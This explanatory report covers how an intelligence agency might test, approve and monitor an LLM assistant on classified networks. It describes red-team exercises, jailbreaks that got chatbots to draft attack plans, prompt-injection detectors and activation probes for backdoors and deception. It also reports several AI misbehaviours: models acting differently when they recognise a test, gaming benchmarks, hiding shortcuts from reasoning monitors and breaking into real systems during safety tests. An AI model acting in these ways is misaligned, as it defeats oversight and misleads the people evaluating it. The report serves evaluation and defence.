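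After unlearning, it could certify only that specified tests had failed to recover the name from one particular file, at one level of compression and after a stated amount of further training. Shkabrii and colleagues themselves warn that passing current benchmarks doesn't prove that information can never be recovered. Maini and colleagues cite a proof that in some situations nobody can verify unlearning, even with a record of the whole training process.

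Unlearning also requires the secret text as its forget set. To remove the pilot's name from a proprietary model, the agency might have to give the name to the vendor, which could be a worse leak than the original one. To fix the contractor's mistake, the agency should discard the fine-tuned weights and repeat the fine-tuning without the report. If it has to keep using the old model in the meantime, unlearning would reduce the risk, but the weights should stay in the report's compartment.

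## How is a system tested before it is approved?

Once the contractor has repeated the fine-tuning without the report that names the pilot, someone must decide whether analysts may use the new model. An ordinary trial can show that the port assistant summarises well, but the agency has to let testers attack it in a red-team exercise to learn what happens when somebody tries to make it fail.

### A red-team exercise from start to finish

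The testers begin with a threat model, a description of who might attack the system, what they want and what they can do. For the port assistant, it might include the port manager, who can write messages but never sees the summaries, and the colleague outside the compartment, who can ask as many questions as they like but can't alter documents. A tester playing the manager is therefore allowed to plant text only in messages, while one playing the colleague gets only a login.

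The agency then decides how much to tell the testers. Testers who know the assistant's standing instructions and can read its logs will find flaws faster, but their results may overstate what an outsider could do. This risk seems acceptable when the attacker may be a foreign intelligence service with a source inside the agency.

Testers should also use the same copy of the model that the agency will run, connected to the tools the agency will use. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, it downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that tests through Z.ai's online service might give different results, especially on security.

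Both people and software then attack the system. People who know the work notice failures that a developer might miss, which is why *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) used clinicians. Software can try far more attacks. In *Malicious Use of Generative AI*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending and programs for Congress, describes automated attackers that reword a prompt, check how well it worked, and repeat until an attack succeeds.

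CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with both published attacks and an automated attacker. It tried 31 published attacks with four malicious tasks and three places to plant the attack text: emails, calendar entries and documents. For each combination of task and place, it found the best attack on one set of scenarios and measured its success on another. This imitates an attacker who practises beforehand, and keeps an attack from scoring well just because it suited the practice scenarios. None of the published attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then ran the automated attacker five times on one task. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones.

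Testers should also vary the number of prompts in an attack. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026) describes tests of 15 proprietary models. Depending on the model, attacks succeeded between 2.2% and 64.9% of the time with a single prompt, and between 7.9% and 88.3% when the attacker could continue the conversation. The models also ranked differently in the two tests, so a buyer who tested only with single prompts might choose the wrong model.

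Before the attacks start, everyone should agree on what counts as a success and how serious each kind is. Someone must also read the records, because automatic scores can mislead. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a hacking exercise by looking up the answer online. A security test can also miss a successful attack. If the assistant's email tool is broken, an attack that took over the model will look like a failure.

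The developers then repair what they can, and the testers try again. This second round needs new attacks as well as the old ones, because a repair may block one wording of an attack and leave the underlying weakness. The new attacks should preferably come from people who haven't seen the repair. The testers also need a set of ordinary tasks to check that the assistant still works. Some scenarios should stay secret, as TrojAI's test models did, because test questions can leak into a model's training data, according to GAO.

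Testing can be dangerous too. According to PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken into real computer systems during safety tests. An agency should test an AI agent on a network that is not connected to any important system, including the agency's own classified systems.

### The Pentagon's medical exercise

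The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office ran an exercise to find weaknesses in two possible uses of LLMs in military medicine: summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice through a chatbot. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence conducted the tests with more than 200 clinicians and health-care analysts, who compared three popular models. The office announced the results in January 2025.

Volunteers from the military health system wrote realistic requests about fictional patients. The organisers hid the models' identities so that a famous name wouldn't influence anyone. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’* (2025) reports that the findings included demographic bias, but a spokesperson gave few other details.

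The exercise produced more than 800 findings of "potential vulnerabilities and biases". That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many requests the participants made, how many findings were duplicates, and how many could have harmed a patient. For example, 800 problems would be alarming in 2,000 conversations but might not be in 200,000. The department hasn't named the models either, so nobody outside it can repeat the comparison.

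The test data may prove more useful than the total. Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that the Defense Department planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for judging future vendors. It was also writing a playbook so that other parts of the department could run similar exercises. An intelligence agency could copy the approach, using translators and port specialists instead of clinicians.

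Military hospitals have since adopted a related tool. The Defense Health Agency's *Ambient listening to support warfighters* (2026) describes software that records appointments and drafts clinical notes. The agency tried it for six weeks in late 2025 and began introducing it worldwide in 2026. A successful trial with cooperative users is useful evidence, but it can't replace testing by people who try to make the tool fail.

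### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI has published the most detailed government tests of named models. It tested Chinese models for what they can do, how easily attackers can mislead them, and whether they refuse dangerous requests.

| Model and date of results | Selected results |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528, September 2025 | 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as leading US models |
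| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind the best US models in ability |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Never hijacked by published attacks, but helped with all ten exploit-writing tasks |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Completed a simulated attack on a company network in 1 of 10 attempts |

The first evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. The hijacking result matters more for the port assistant, because strangers write most of what it reads, while its users are cleared analysts, some of whom have good reasons to ask about weapons.

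The announcement was also political. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared in it that "American AI dominates", and the evaluation was a response to a presidential plan that calls for American leadership in AI. These politics are a reason to examine the choice of tests, though CAISI's later work suggests that it wasn't only looking for bad news. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models, and that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to run than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks.

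The V4 evaluation also shows why buyers need private tests. According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) committed to its benchmarks in advance and found that V4 was closer to GPT-5, which was then eight months old. V4 scored 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79% on a well-known public programming test. They scored 44% and 60% on one that CAISI had kept private. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions or on similar ones, so a vendor's published scores can make a model look better than it is.

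GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about computer attacks, but it refused none of ten longer tasks that asked it to develop working exploits without stating a malicious purpose. A buyer who saw only the first result would have concluded that the model was cautious. Safeguards also offer less protection in an open-weight model, because anyone who runs it can remove them.

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and that its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. One success in ten attempts gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 45% for the true success rate. The network also had no defenders and contained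 a deliberate route in, so the result shows only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly protected systems.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report in November that Chinese models may differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. A backdoor is the clearest example, because a model could resist every hijacking attempt and still contain one.

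### GAO's test of public chatbots

GAO examined whether someone planning an attack could get useful help from publicly available chatbots. In spring 2026, its investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. They randomly assigned each chatbot to one scenario, either a homemade bomb or an attack on the electrical grid, and tested it once.

All four chatbots produced plans that GAO judged feasible, each in less than 12 hours. The companies' safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past them with well-known methods. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, does not identify which chatbot produced which plan. The investigators checked the plans by doing their own research, carrying out surveillance and interviewing experts. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test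 despite safeguards* (2026) reports that one of the experts commanded a big-city bomb squad.

GAO succeeded in all four of its attempts, which is strong evidence that these safeguards were inadequate in the spring. If the chatbots had stopped even half of such attempts, GAO would have had only about a 6% chance of succeeding every time. One trial per company is too few to rank the companies. They told GAO that they have since improved their models and safeguards.

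It is harder to determine how much the chatbots added. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new and says the chatbots assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. The best way to measure the time saved would be to give a second group of investigators the same task with only an ordinary search engine.

An intelligence agency can learn more from GAO's method than from its results. The investigators had a realistic goal, kept trying after refusals, and asked specialists whether the answers would work. The agency could test the port assistant the same way. It could ask a tester to identify the agency's source, give her an ordinary login and several days, and then ask an officer who knows the source whether she succeeded.

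### What no successes in 300 attempts means

Suppose the testers try 300 injected instructions on the port assistant and none works. The true success rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, the testers set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

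None of the 300 attempts worked, so the true success rate could be as high as about 1%. When no attempts work, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. If one of the 300 had worked, the limit would rise to about 1.6%.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker who makes *k* attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts give the attacker a 63% chance. The table shows how many attempts testers must make without a success to rule out rates that would help an attacker.

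| Attempts without a success | Highest plausible rate | Attacker's chance in 100 attempts | Attacker's chance in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |

These are the worst cases that fit the results, and the true rate could be far lower. But to be 95% sure that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, an agency would need to run about 58,000 test attacks and see all of them fail. Only software can run that many, so human testers alone can find flaws but can seldom show that they are very rare.

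The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the testers reworded each of ten kinds of attack 30 times, they may have learned little more than they would from ten attempts. If rewording never changes whether a kind of attack works, as many as 26% of kinds could plausibly work.

Even these figures are optimistic, because adaptive attackers don't choose attacks at random. Suppose one wording in a hundred works nearly every time and the rest never do. Testers who sample wordings at random will measure a success rate of about 1%, but an attacker who finds the right wording will succeed nearly every time. This is why the attacks CAISI tailored to one model did so much better than the standard ones.

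It is better to report how much work it took to break the system, as CAISI did when it counted the automated attacker's rounds. A finding such as "three skilled testers with full access failed for two weeks" is harder to compare across systems than a percentage, but it gives the approving official a better idea of what a determined adversary would need.

### Why a good result may not carry over

Most testers don't have security clearances, so they work with made-up material. The Pentagon used fictional patients, and CAISI's hijacking test uses invented emails, calendars and documents. The port's real messages contain slang, misspellings, scanned forms and genuine orders in a foreign language, any of which could change how the model reacts to a planted instruction. An agency can use outside testers to find general weaknesses, but it needs a smaller group of cleared testers to repeat the important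 attacks on the classified network with real documents.

The model may also change after approval. A vendor might release a new version, the contractor might fine-tune it again, or the agency might compress it to fit its hardware. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it used a compressed version because Z.ai appeared to serve the same one to its customers, and it reproduced some of the developer's scores to check that compression hadn't noticeably degraded the model. In its 2024 guidance on deploying AI systems, the NSA advises fully evaluating a new version of a model before switching to it.

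A full evaluation for every small change would be slow. In its research guide for AI Forge, DARPA asks for behavioural "diff testing", which means giving the old and new versions the same inputs and examining where their responses differ. For the port assistant, the agency could run last month's messages through both versions after each change. If the new version reports fewer ships or asks to send more emails, testers know which responses to examine. The comparison can't reveal a change that appears only in response to messages nobody has sent yet.

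A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Artificial tests have telltale signs, such as tidy invented names, an unusually tempting secret, or a malicious instruction in the only email in the inbox. During training, the model may have learned that careful behaviour earns rewards in such situations. DARPA warns that capable agents can game today's benchmarks once they detect a test environment, and that the results don't credibly predict performance in real use.

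Running more attempts does not help if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. If a model follows planted instructions 2% of the time in real work but never when it recognises a test, testers who run 30,000 attempts in an obvious test will see no failures and wrongly conclude that the rate is below 0.01%. Developers have reported since at least 2025 that models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. Testers can search for such remarks and compare the model's behaviour with and without them. But a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, so the absence of remarks is only weak evidence that it did not.

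Realistic tests help more. The agency could replay two hundred messages from a real night, with an instruction planted in one of them, and give the model its usual software and permissions. This is easier on a classified network, where the model can't check a public website or live service to see whether the messages are real. The testers should still ask a separate model to guess which sessions are tests. If it can easily distinguish them from real sessions, the model being tested probably can too.

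### Who approves a model for classified use?

In the US government, one authorising official is responsible for approving a computer system. The official reviews the evidence on its security and signs an authority to operate, accepting the remaining risk on the agency's behalf. The approval covers a whole system in a particular setting, so the port assistant's document store, permissions and email tool matter as much as its model. A cloud provider also needs authorisation at the right Impact Level, which a contract to supply models for classified networks doesn't by itself provide.

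The approval procedure is older than LLMs. Assessors know how to check whether a mail server has the latest security patches and who holds its passwords, but they have no generally accepted pass mark for prompt injection or hallucination. The approving official therefore has to judge whether a 0.1% hijacking rate is low enough for an assistant that can email a whole division.

White House policy on this has changed. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon said in January 2025 that its two medical uses would follow all the risk-management practices required by the Biden administration's 2024 national security memorandum on AI if they went into service and met the memorandum's definition. The Trump administration's newer instruction, NSPM-11, sets deadlines for speeding up procurement and proposing standard tests.

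In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress also required the Pentagon to set up a team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, and ordered it to keep DeepSeek's models off its systems. Civilian agencies may get more help when they buy AI models. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to support evaluations for a platform called USAi.

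A separate executive order from June 2026 covers models before their public release. Finley reports that it set up a framework for the government to spend up to a month examining the national security risks of the most advanced systems. Developers take part voluntarily. PYMNTS reported that the framework would exempt open-weight models, which is a serious gap for agencies that want to run such models themselves. An examination for dangers to the public also wouldn't test whether the port assistant keeps its compartments separate, so it can't replace an agency's own approval.

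The administration can also act without a developer's agreement. Ten days after signing the order, it directed Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic thought the security concern didn't justify the directive, but complied by switching the models off for every customer.

### Strict approval and the cost of delay

The argument for strict approval is that mistakes are hard to reverse. If a faulty assistant reveals a source's name to the wrong person, withdrawing the assistant won't make the name secret again. Technology also becomes expensive to remove once people rely on it. The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying that equipment because it was cheap and it worked, even after Congress warned about it in 2012. Removing it later took years and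 cost billions of dollars.

People who want stricter rules also distrust tests run by sellers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the Pentagon lead its own testing, set safety thresholds for purchases, allow red teaming before deployment and keep testing throughout a model's life. The difference between DeepSeek's own figures and CAISI's supports the proposal that the Pentagon lead its own testing.

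But waiting leaves agencies with weaker tools. The CIA's Ratcliffe said that new technology used to need at least nine months of security assessment, and CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the best American models. An agency that spent nine months assessing a new American model would start using it around the time a foreign service could download a Chinese model of similar ability. During the assessment, the agency's analysts would be using an older and probably less secure model.

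Delay can also leave other systems undefended. Finley reports that when the administration restricted Anthropic's models, cybersecurity experts asked it to reverse the decision. They argued that taking away the best defensive tools "without a good reason" was dangerous while adversaries were advancing quickly. Some of them work for companies that use such tools, but their argument doesn't depend on that. If Mythos can find a flaw in a classified system within hours, each month without it gives someone else more time to exploit that flaw.

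Much of the conflict comes from treating approval as a single decision about a model. The agency could test the port assistant's permission checks, document store and mail gateway thoroughly and approve them once, since they change slowly and their protection doesn't depend on how the model behaves. A new model could then go into that system after a few weeks of testing, at first only to summarise messages for analysts who can open the originals. The email tool would stay off until the model had passed a longer red-team exercise. This would delay the most dangerous feature without keeping analysts on an old model. It would work only if the authorising official could resist pressure to switch everything on at once.

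## What can be caught while the system is in use?

Even an approved assistant will receive messages that no tester thought of, so Reese and colleagues recommend filtering and continuous monitoring while a model is running. Suppose an analyst asks the port assistant to summarise last night's messages about the *Marisol* and email the result to the port desk. Software can check the messages before the model reads them, the model's internal activity while it works, its written reasoning, the email it tries to send and the summary. A log of all this lets investigators find out what went wrong.

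### Incoming documents

A small detector can screen each message for injected instructions before the assistant reads it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measured false alarms by replaying the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks with no attack present, so every alarm was false. The fifteen detectors it tested flagged anywhere from none to more than 90% of the harmless tool results. One detector, PIGuard, gave its highest score to a notice containing only the words "Password updated."

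Liu then planted attacks and set each detector so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text. Besides AgentDojo, the tests covered τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and BIPIA, which hides instructions in emails, tables and programming advice.

| Detector | Harmless agent results flagged at the default setting | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0–0.7% | 82% | 100% | 38% |
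| Wolf Defender | 0–0.9% | 74% | 91% | 4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0–0.6% | 69% | 58% | 10% |
| PIGuard | 11–30% | 2% | 53% | 95% |

The form of the training data explains much of this. PIGuard was trained on more than a thousand BIPIA inputs. It was also trained on most of the attacks that Liu used in τ-bench, but as short prompts, and it caught those attacks no more often than unfamiliar ones. Horizon-Labs was trained on tool results with instructions planted in them. An agency would therefore do best to train a detector on the kind of intercepts it handles, with planted instructions added. Liu did not adapt the attacks to the detectors, so an adversary who did would evade detection more often than these figures suggest.

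An intelligence agency is likely to get more false alarms than most users, because much of its document store is harmless text on security topics. The detectors in *PIDS-Bench* (2026) wrongly flagged between 15% and 47% of such text.

A prompt injection detector may work better if it also sees the user's question. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026), a detector that saw only the retrieved text caught 89% of attacks with a 7% false alarm rate, while one that also saw the question caught about 99% with less than half the false alarms. But when Liu gave the user's request to the Sheltron detector, whose documentation doesn't describe that use, its false alarm rate on τ-bench rose from 4% to 70%. A detector probably has to learn to use the question during training.

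Screening adds little delay. *BELLS-O* (2026) timed PIGuard at about 0.03 seconds per text on most of its test sets and 1.1 seconds on one with long prompts. At those speeds, screening two hundred messages would take between six seconds and four minutes, which is fast enough for an overnight run.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 100,000 documents arrive and 10 are hostile. A detector that catches 90% of attacks with a 1% false alarm rate will flag nine of the hostile documents and about 1,000 of the harmless ones. Reviewing all of these alarms at five minutes each would take one person about 84 hours. Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real, so someone who dismissed them all unread would almost always be right but would miss every attack.

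A second check on the flagged documents can make this manageable, but only if its mistakes differ from the first check's. The table assumes that the second check has the same error rates as the first.

| Second check | Alarms left | Real attacks among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,009 | 9 |
| Errs independently of the first | 18 | 8 |
| Repeats half of the first check's false alarms | About 510 | 8 |
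| Makes exactly the same mistakes | 1,009 | 9 |

With independent checks, the review takes an hour and a half, but the system misses about two of the ten attacks instead of one.

The agency could instead run both checks on every document and investigate an alarm from either. Independent checks would then miss only 1% of attacks but raise about 2,000 false alarms. If the same wording fools both checks, they would still miss 10%.

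False alarms also build up over a long task. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% false alarm rate per check gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent checks. At 1% per message, the port assistant would have an 87% chance of at least one false alarm in a night of 200 harmless messages. If any alarm stopped the whole summary, analysts would seldom get a summary. It would be better to set aside only the flagged message and tell the analyst that it is missing from the summary.

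An agency also has to choose the score that triggers an alarm, and a small trial isn't enough to set it. By Gao's formula, the agency needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95% confident that its threshold keeps false alarms below 5%, and at least 299 to keep them below 1% with the same confidence.

### Probes on the model's internal activity

Two detectors that read the same text are likely to make some of the same mistakes. A probe uses different evidence. It is a simple classifier trained to recognise a pattern in the long lists of numbers that a model's layers produce as the model processes each token. The simplest kind uses the same formula as some backdoor scanners, but applies it to the numbers for the current token rather than to the model's weights. Its result should be near 1 for harmful text and near 0 for harmless text.

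The model has already calculated these numbers, so a probe takes little extra computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that probing every layer of a model with 27 billion weights takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running a separate model with 4 billion weights. They also found that combining a probe with a separate classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. The probe's judgements were less correlated with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' were with each other, so a probe and a text classifier make a better pair than two text classifiers.

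A probe produces a score for every token, and its accuracy depends heavily on how the software combines these scores. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes for detecting requests for help with computer attacks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The table shows results on very long inputs.

| Method | Harmless inputs flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole input | 0.5% | 99% |
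| Highest scores anywhere in the input (two versions) | 8% and 82% | 0.4% and 0% |
| Highest average over any ten tokens | 1.2% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.7% | 6% |

One hostile sentence hardly changes the average score of a long document. Using only the highest token scores catches the sentence, but a few odd tokens can then cause a false alarm. Averaging scores over short windows largely avoids both problems.

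The ten-token probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues got their best results by using the probe for clear cases and sending the uncertain ones, about 8%, to the language model. Google now uses probes in Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt.

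The strongest recent results come from Reflection AI, one of the companies the War Department chose to supply models for classified networks. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe that retains information from earlier in a conversation. They trained it on more than a million labelled requests, actions and explanations to teach it where in a conversation harm occurs. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7% by reading the text. The probe wrongly flagged 5.4% of the harmless sessions in the main test, many of which were deliberately difficult, and 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions.

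Text classifiers did better in some other tests, raising even fewer false alarms on the coding sessions and catching more single harmful requests when the false alarm rate had to stay low. When the researchers replayed attacks on Reflection's model, the probe cut the share that succeeded unnoticed from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacker had never faced the probe, so this tested the probe only against fixed attacks.

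With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced the system's output by 4.8% when it shared a processor with the model, and the typical wait for the first word rose from 0.29 to 0.39 seconds. Giving the probe its own processor cut the loss to 0.6%. An agency could easily accept either slowdown, but getting access to a proprietary model's internal activity may be harder.

These probes look for users who want help with hacking, so an agency would have to train its own to find injected instructions or leaks. In Gao's study, one probe had a ROC-AUC of 0.92 at predicting whether an agent would follow an injected instruction. But when Gao set its threshold for a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of 38 cases in which the agent did. The probe ranked cases well overall but poorly among the highest scores, where a practical alarm has to operate. Other monitors in the study caught 64% and 72% of cases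 at the same false alarm rate on different tasks. Probes can therefore be useful, but a buyer should ask for the detection rate at a stated false alarm rate.

### Can a probe catch a backdoor or a lie?

Probes could be especially useful against backdoors because they only have to detect the model's reaction to a trigger, whereas a scanner has to find the trigger before anyone uses it. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes tests in which MacDiarmid and colleagues used simple probes on backdoored "sleeper agent" models. The probes distinguished the models' deceptive state from their normal one with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. The examples used to train the probes contained no information about the trigger or the planted behaviour, which a buyer wouldn't have either. A foreign service could make detection harder by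 training its backdoor to evade such a probe.

Results on deception in general are less consistent. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes trained on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions have scored between 0.96 and 0.999 at detecting strategic deception that was not in their training data. But it also reports that the probes averaged 0.376, worse than guessing, across four models on material outside their training domain.

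A probe can do worse than guessing if it has learned the wrong pattern. If all its training examples come from a model that answers honestly, the true answer is always the one the model is supposed to give, and the probe may learn to recognise the intended answer instead of the true one. If the model later learns to lie in reply to yes-or-no questions, a probe that has learned this pattern will be wrong every time. In one experiment, adding deceptive examples to the probe's training data fixed this and raised the ROC-AUC from near zero to 1.0, even on a model that had learned to lie because training rewarded it.

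A single lie detector is also unlikely to catch every type of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a universal probe improved ROC-AUC by 0.032 over their baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. They chose the best probes after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper bound. For the port assistant, it would make sense to train one probe on summaries that deliberately omit a ship and another on attempts to send information to the wrong people.

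### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second model can check it for signs of trouble. If the port assistant writes that it will add the whole division to an email because a message asked it to share its summary widely, the monitor can stop the email. Alfano and colleagues cite research in which written reasoning revealed misconduct that was harder to detect from actions and answers alone. Kimi K3's 72.7% is a rough guide to how well such a monitor performs, since it read the model's reasoning as well as requests and tool calls. Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking everything with a model as capable as the assistant could double the computing cost. Each step would also have to wait for the monitor to finish its check.

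The method depends on the model continuing to write down what it is doing. Alfano and colleagues also cite research showing that written reasoning can become less reliable when a model is trained against the monitor that reads it. If a developer penalised a model whenever its reasoning mentioned taking a shortcut, the model could learn to stop mentioning shortcuts but still take them. Anyone who judged the training by the reasoning alone would then think the problem was shrinking.

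The contractor who fine-tunes the port assistant could easily make a similar mistake by rewarding reasoning that looks careful. An agency should forbid this in the contract and ask the vendor whether it rewarded such reasoning in its own training. Even then, the agency has good reason to investigate suspicious reasoning but can't take innocent reasoning as proof that the model behaved well.

### Tool calls and answers

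Ordinary software can check a proposed tool call against fixed rules, as CaMeL's interpreter does. A rule that limits email to a list of approved addresses adds almost no delay and stops every message to any other address, regardless of why the model wrote it. It also blocks legitimate emails to people who aren't on the list, and it can't detect a misleading summary sent to an approved address.

Harder cases need a probe or a second model, and these can act in time only if the tool waits for them. *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents software for running probes, distinguishes inline probes, which can stop an answer midway, from asynchronous ones, which only observe. The owner of an inline probe must decide what happens if it is too slow or fails. In the port assistant, a summary could then go ahead with a warning, but an email should wait.

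Instead of stopping the model, a system could correct it while it works. DARPA wants research on such systems, which might change an agent's instructions, adjust its internal activity or take away a tool. At the port, taking away the email tool for the rest of a session seems a sensible first response, because after a false alarm the analyst would only have to send the email herself.

A checker should also review the finished answer, together with the request that produced it. Cunningham and colleagues found that when a checker saw only the output, attackers could get past it by telling the model to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals. Similarly, a colleague at the port could ask the assistant to call the pilot "the gardener", and a filter that searches for the pilot's name would miss the answer.

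The final system guards Anthropic's Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. It used about a fortieth as much computing power as an earlier design that ran a classifier on every exchange. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts.

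Both figures are impressive, but the false alarm rate comes from questions asked by the general public, who seldom ask about weapons. Analysts who study a foreign weapons programme ask about them routinely, so an agency that bought this system would have to measure the false alarm rate again on their questions.

### The analyst as a check

Many designs leave the final decision to a person, who may not be paying close attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two errors caused by automation bias: people follow wrong advice, and they overlook problems that a system didn't flag. An analyst might forward a summary with the wrong sailing date, or might not notice a ship is missing if no alarm appeared. Better detectors could make the second error more common by giving analysts more reason to assume that nothing is wrong when there is no alarm.

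The closest of these experiments to intelligence work asked members of the general public and participants from the US Military Academy at West Point to identify objects with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that the West Point group was significantly less likely than the public to follow wrong advice on easy cases. This suggests that training or background can help. But identifying an object takes seconds, so the result may not hold for an analyst reading her fortieth summary of the week. People who resist bad advice may also reject good advice, so an agency should measure both.

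Explanations don't reliably stop people from relying too much on AI. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises studies in which explanations increased over-reliance, and others in which they reduced it because checking the answer was easier than doing the task alone. If an assistant reports that the *Marisol* sailed on Thursday, a link to the harbour log is therefore likely to help the reader more than a fluent paragraph of reasoning, which may do harm. DARPA also worries about software that produces convincing explanations that don't match what the model did.

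According to the same summary of research, people rely on AI less when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. An analyst could write down her own judgment before opening the assistant's draft. This takes time, so it would suit key judgments better than nightly summaries.

Warnings work only if people read them, and frequent false alarms lead people to ignore a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping users form accurate expectations of a system's performance. A note that the assistant got 3% of sailing dates wrong last month would do this better than a permanent banner about possible mistakes. The agency could occasionally plant an error in a practice summary and count how many analysts catch it, to find out whether they are still checking.

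### Logs and repairs on a classified network

The assistant's log could become one of the most sensitive files an agency has, because it contains questions, retrieved passages and answers from every compartment. If the log carries the labels of everything in it, hardly anyone will be allowed to read it, even among the security staff who need it. Giving those staff access to the whole log would create an ideal target for a spy.

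A compromise is to keep two records. A widely readable one would list times, model versions, tools used and alarm scores, while a second would hold the text and stay in its compartment. Investigators could look for patterns in the first and request access to the second. The first record would still need protection, since a burst of searches on the night a ship docked could reveal the agency's interest in the ship.

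Investigators also need to know which documents each summary used. DARPA points out that an agent's failure may begin with a small event many steps earlier, and wants verifiable records that let people trace the cause. If staff discover in May that a message from March was false, deleting it won't correct the summaries that relied on it, or later ones that relied on those. With a complete log, software could list every affected summary and everyone who received one.

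Suppliers can't see failures on an isolated network, and the agency may not be allowed to send them a message that caused a failure. Agency staff can try to reproduce the failure with invented names and an invented port. That should work for a general weakness, but a backdoor may respond only to the exact phrase the agency can't disclose. Supplier staff with the right clearances could then investigate on site, though they might not be the engineers who know the model best.

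Repairs are slow even without an air gap. Microsoft needed up to five months to fix EchoLeak in a service it runs itself. A new model for a classified network also has to pass the agency's tests and cross the gap, along with its probes. A probe depends on the internal activity of a particular model, so an update can make it unreliable without any visible fault. The agency should retest the probe on known attacks and harmless messages before relying on it.

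In the meantime, staff need measures they can take the same day without waiting for the supplier. They could turn off the email tool, remove the hostile message from search, add a rule that blocks similar messages, or return to the previous model. The authorising official should approve these steps in advance, and the agency should keep the previous model with the probes and thresholds that fit it.
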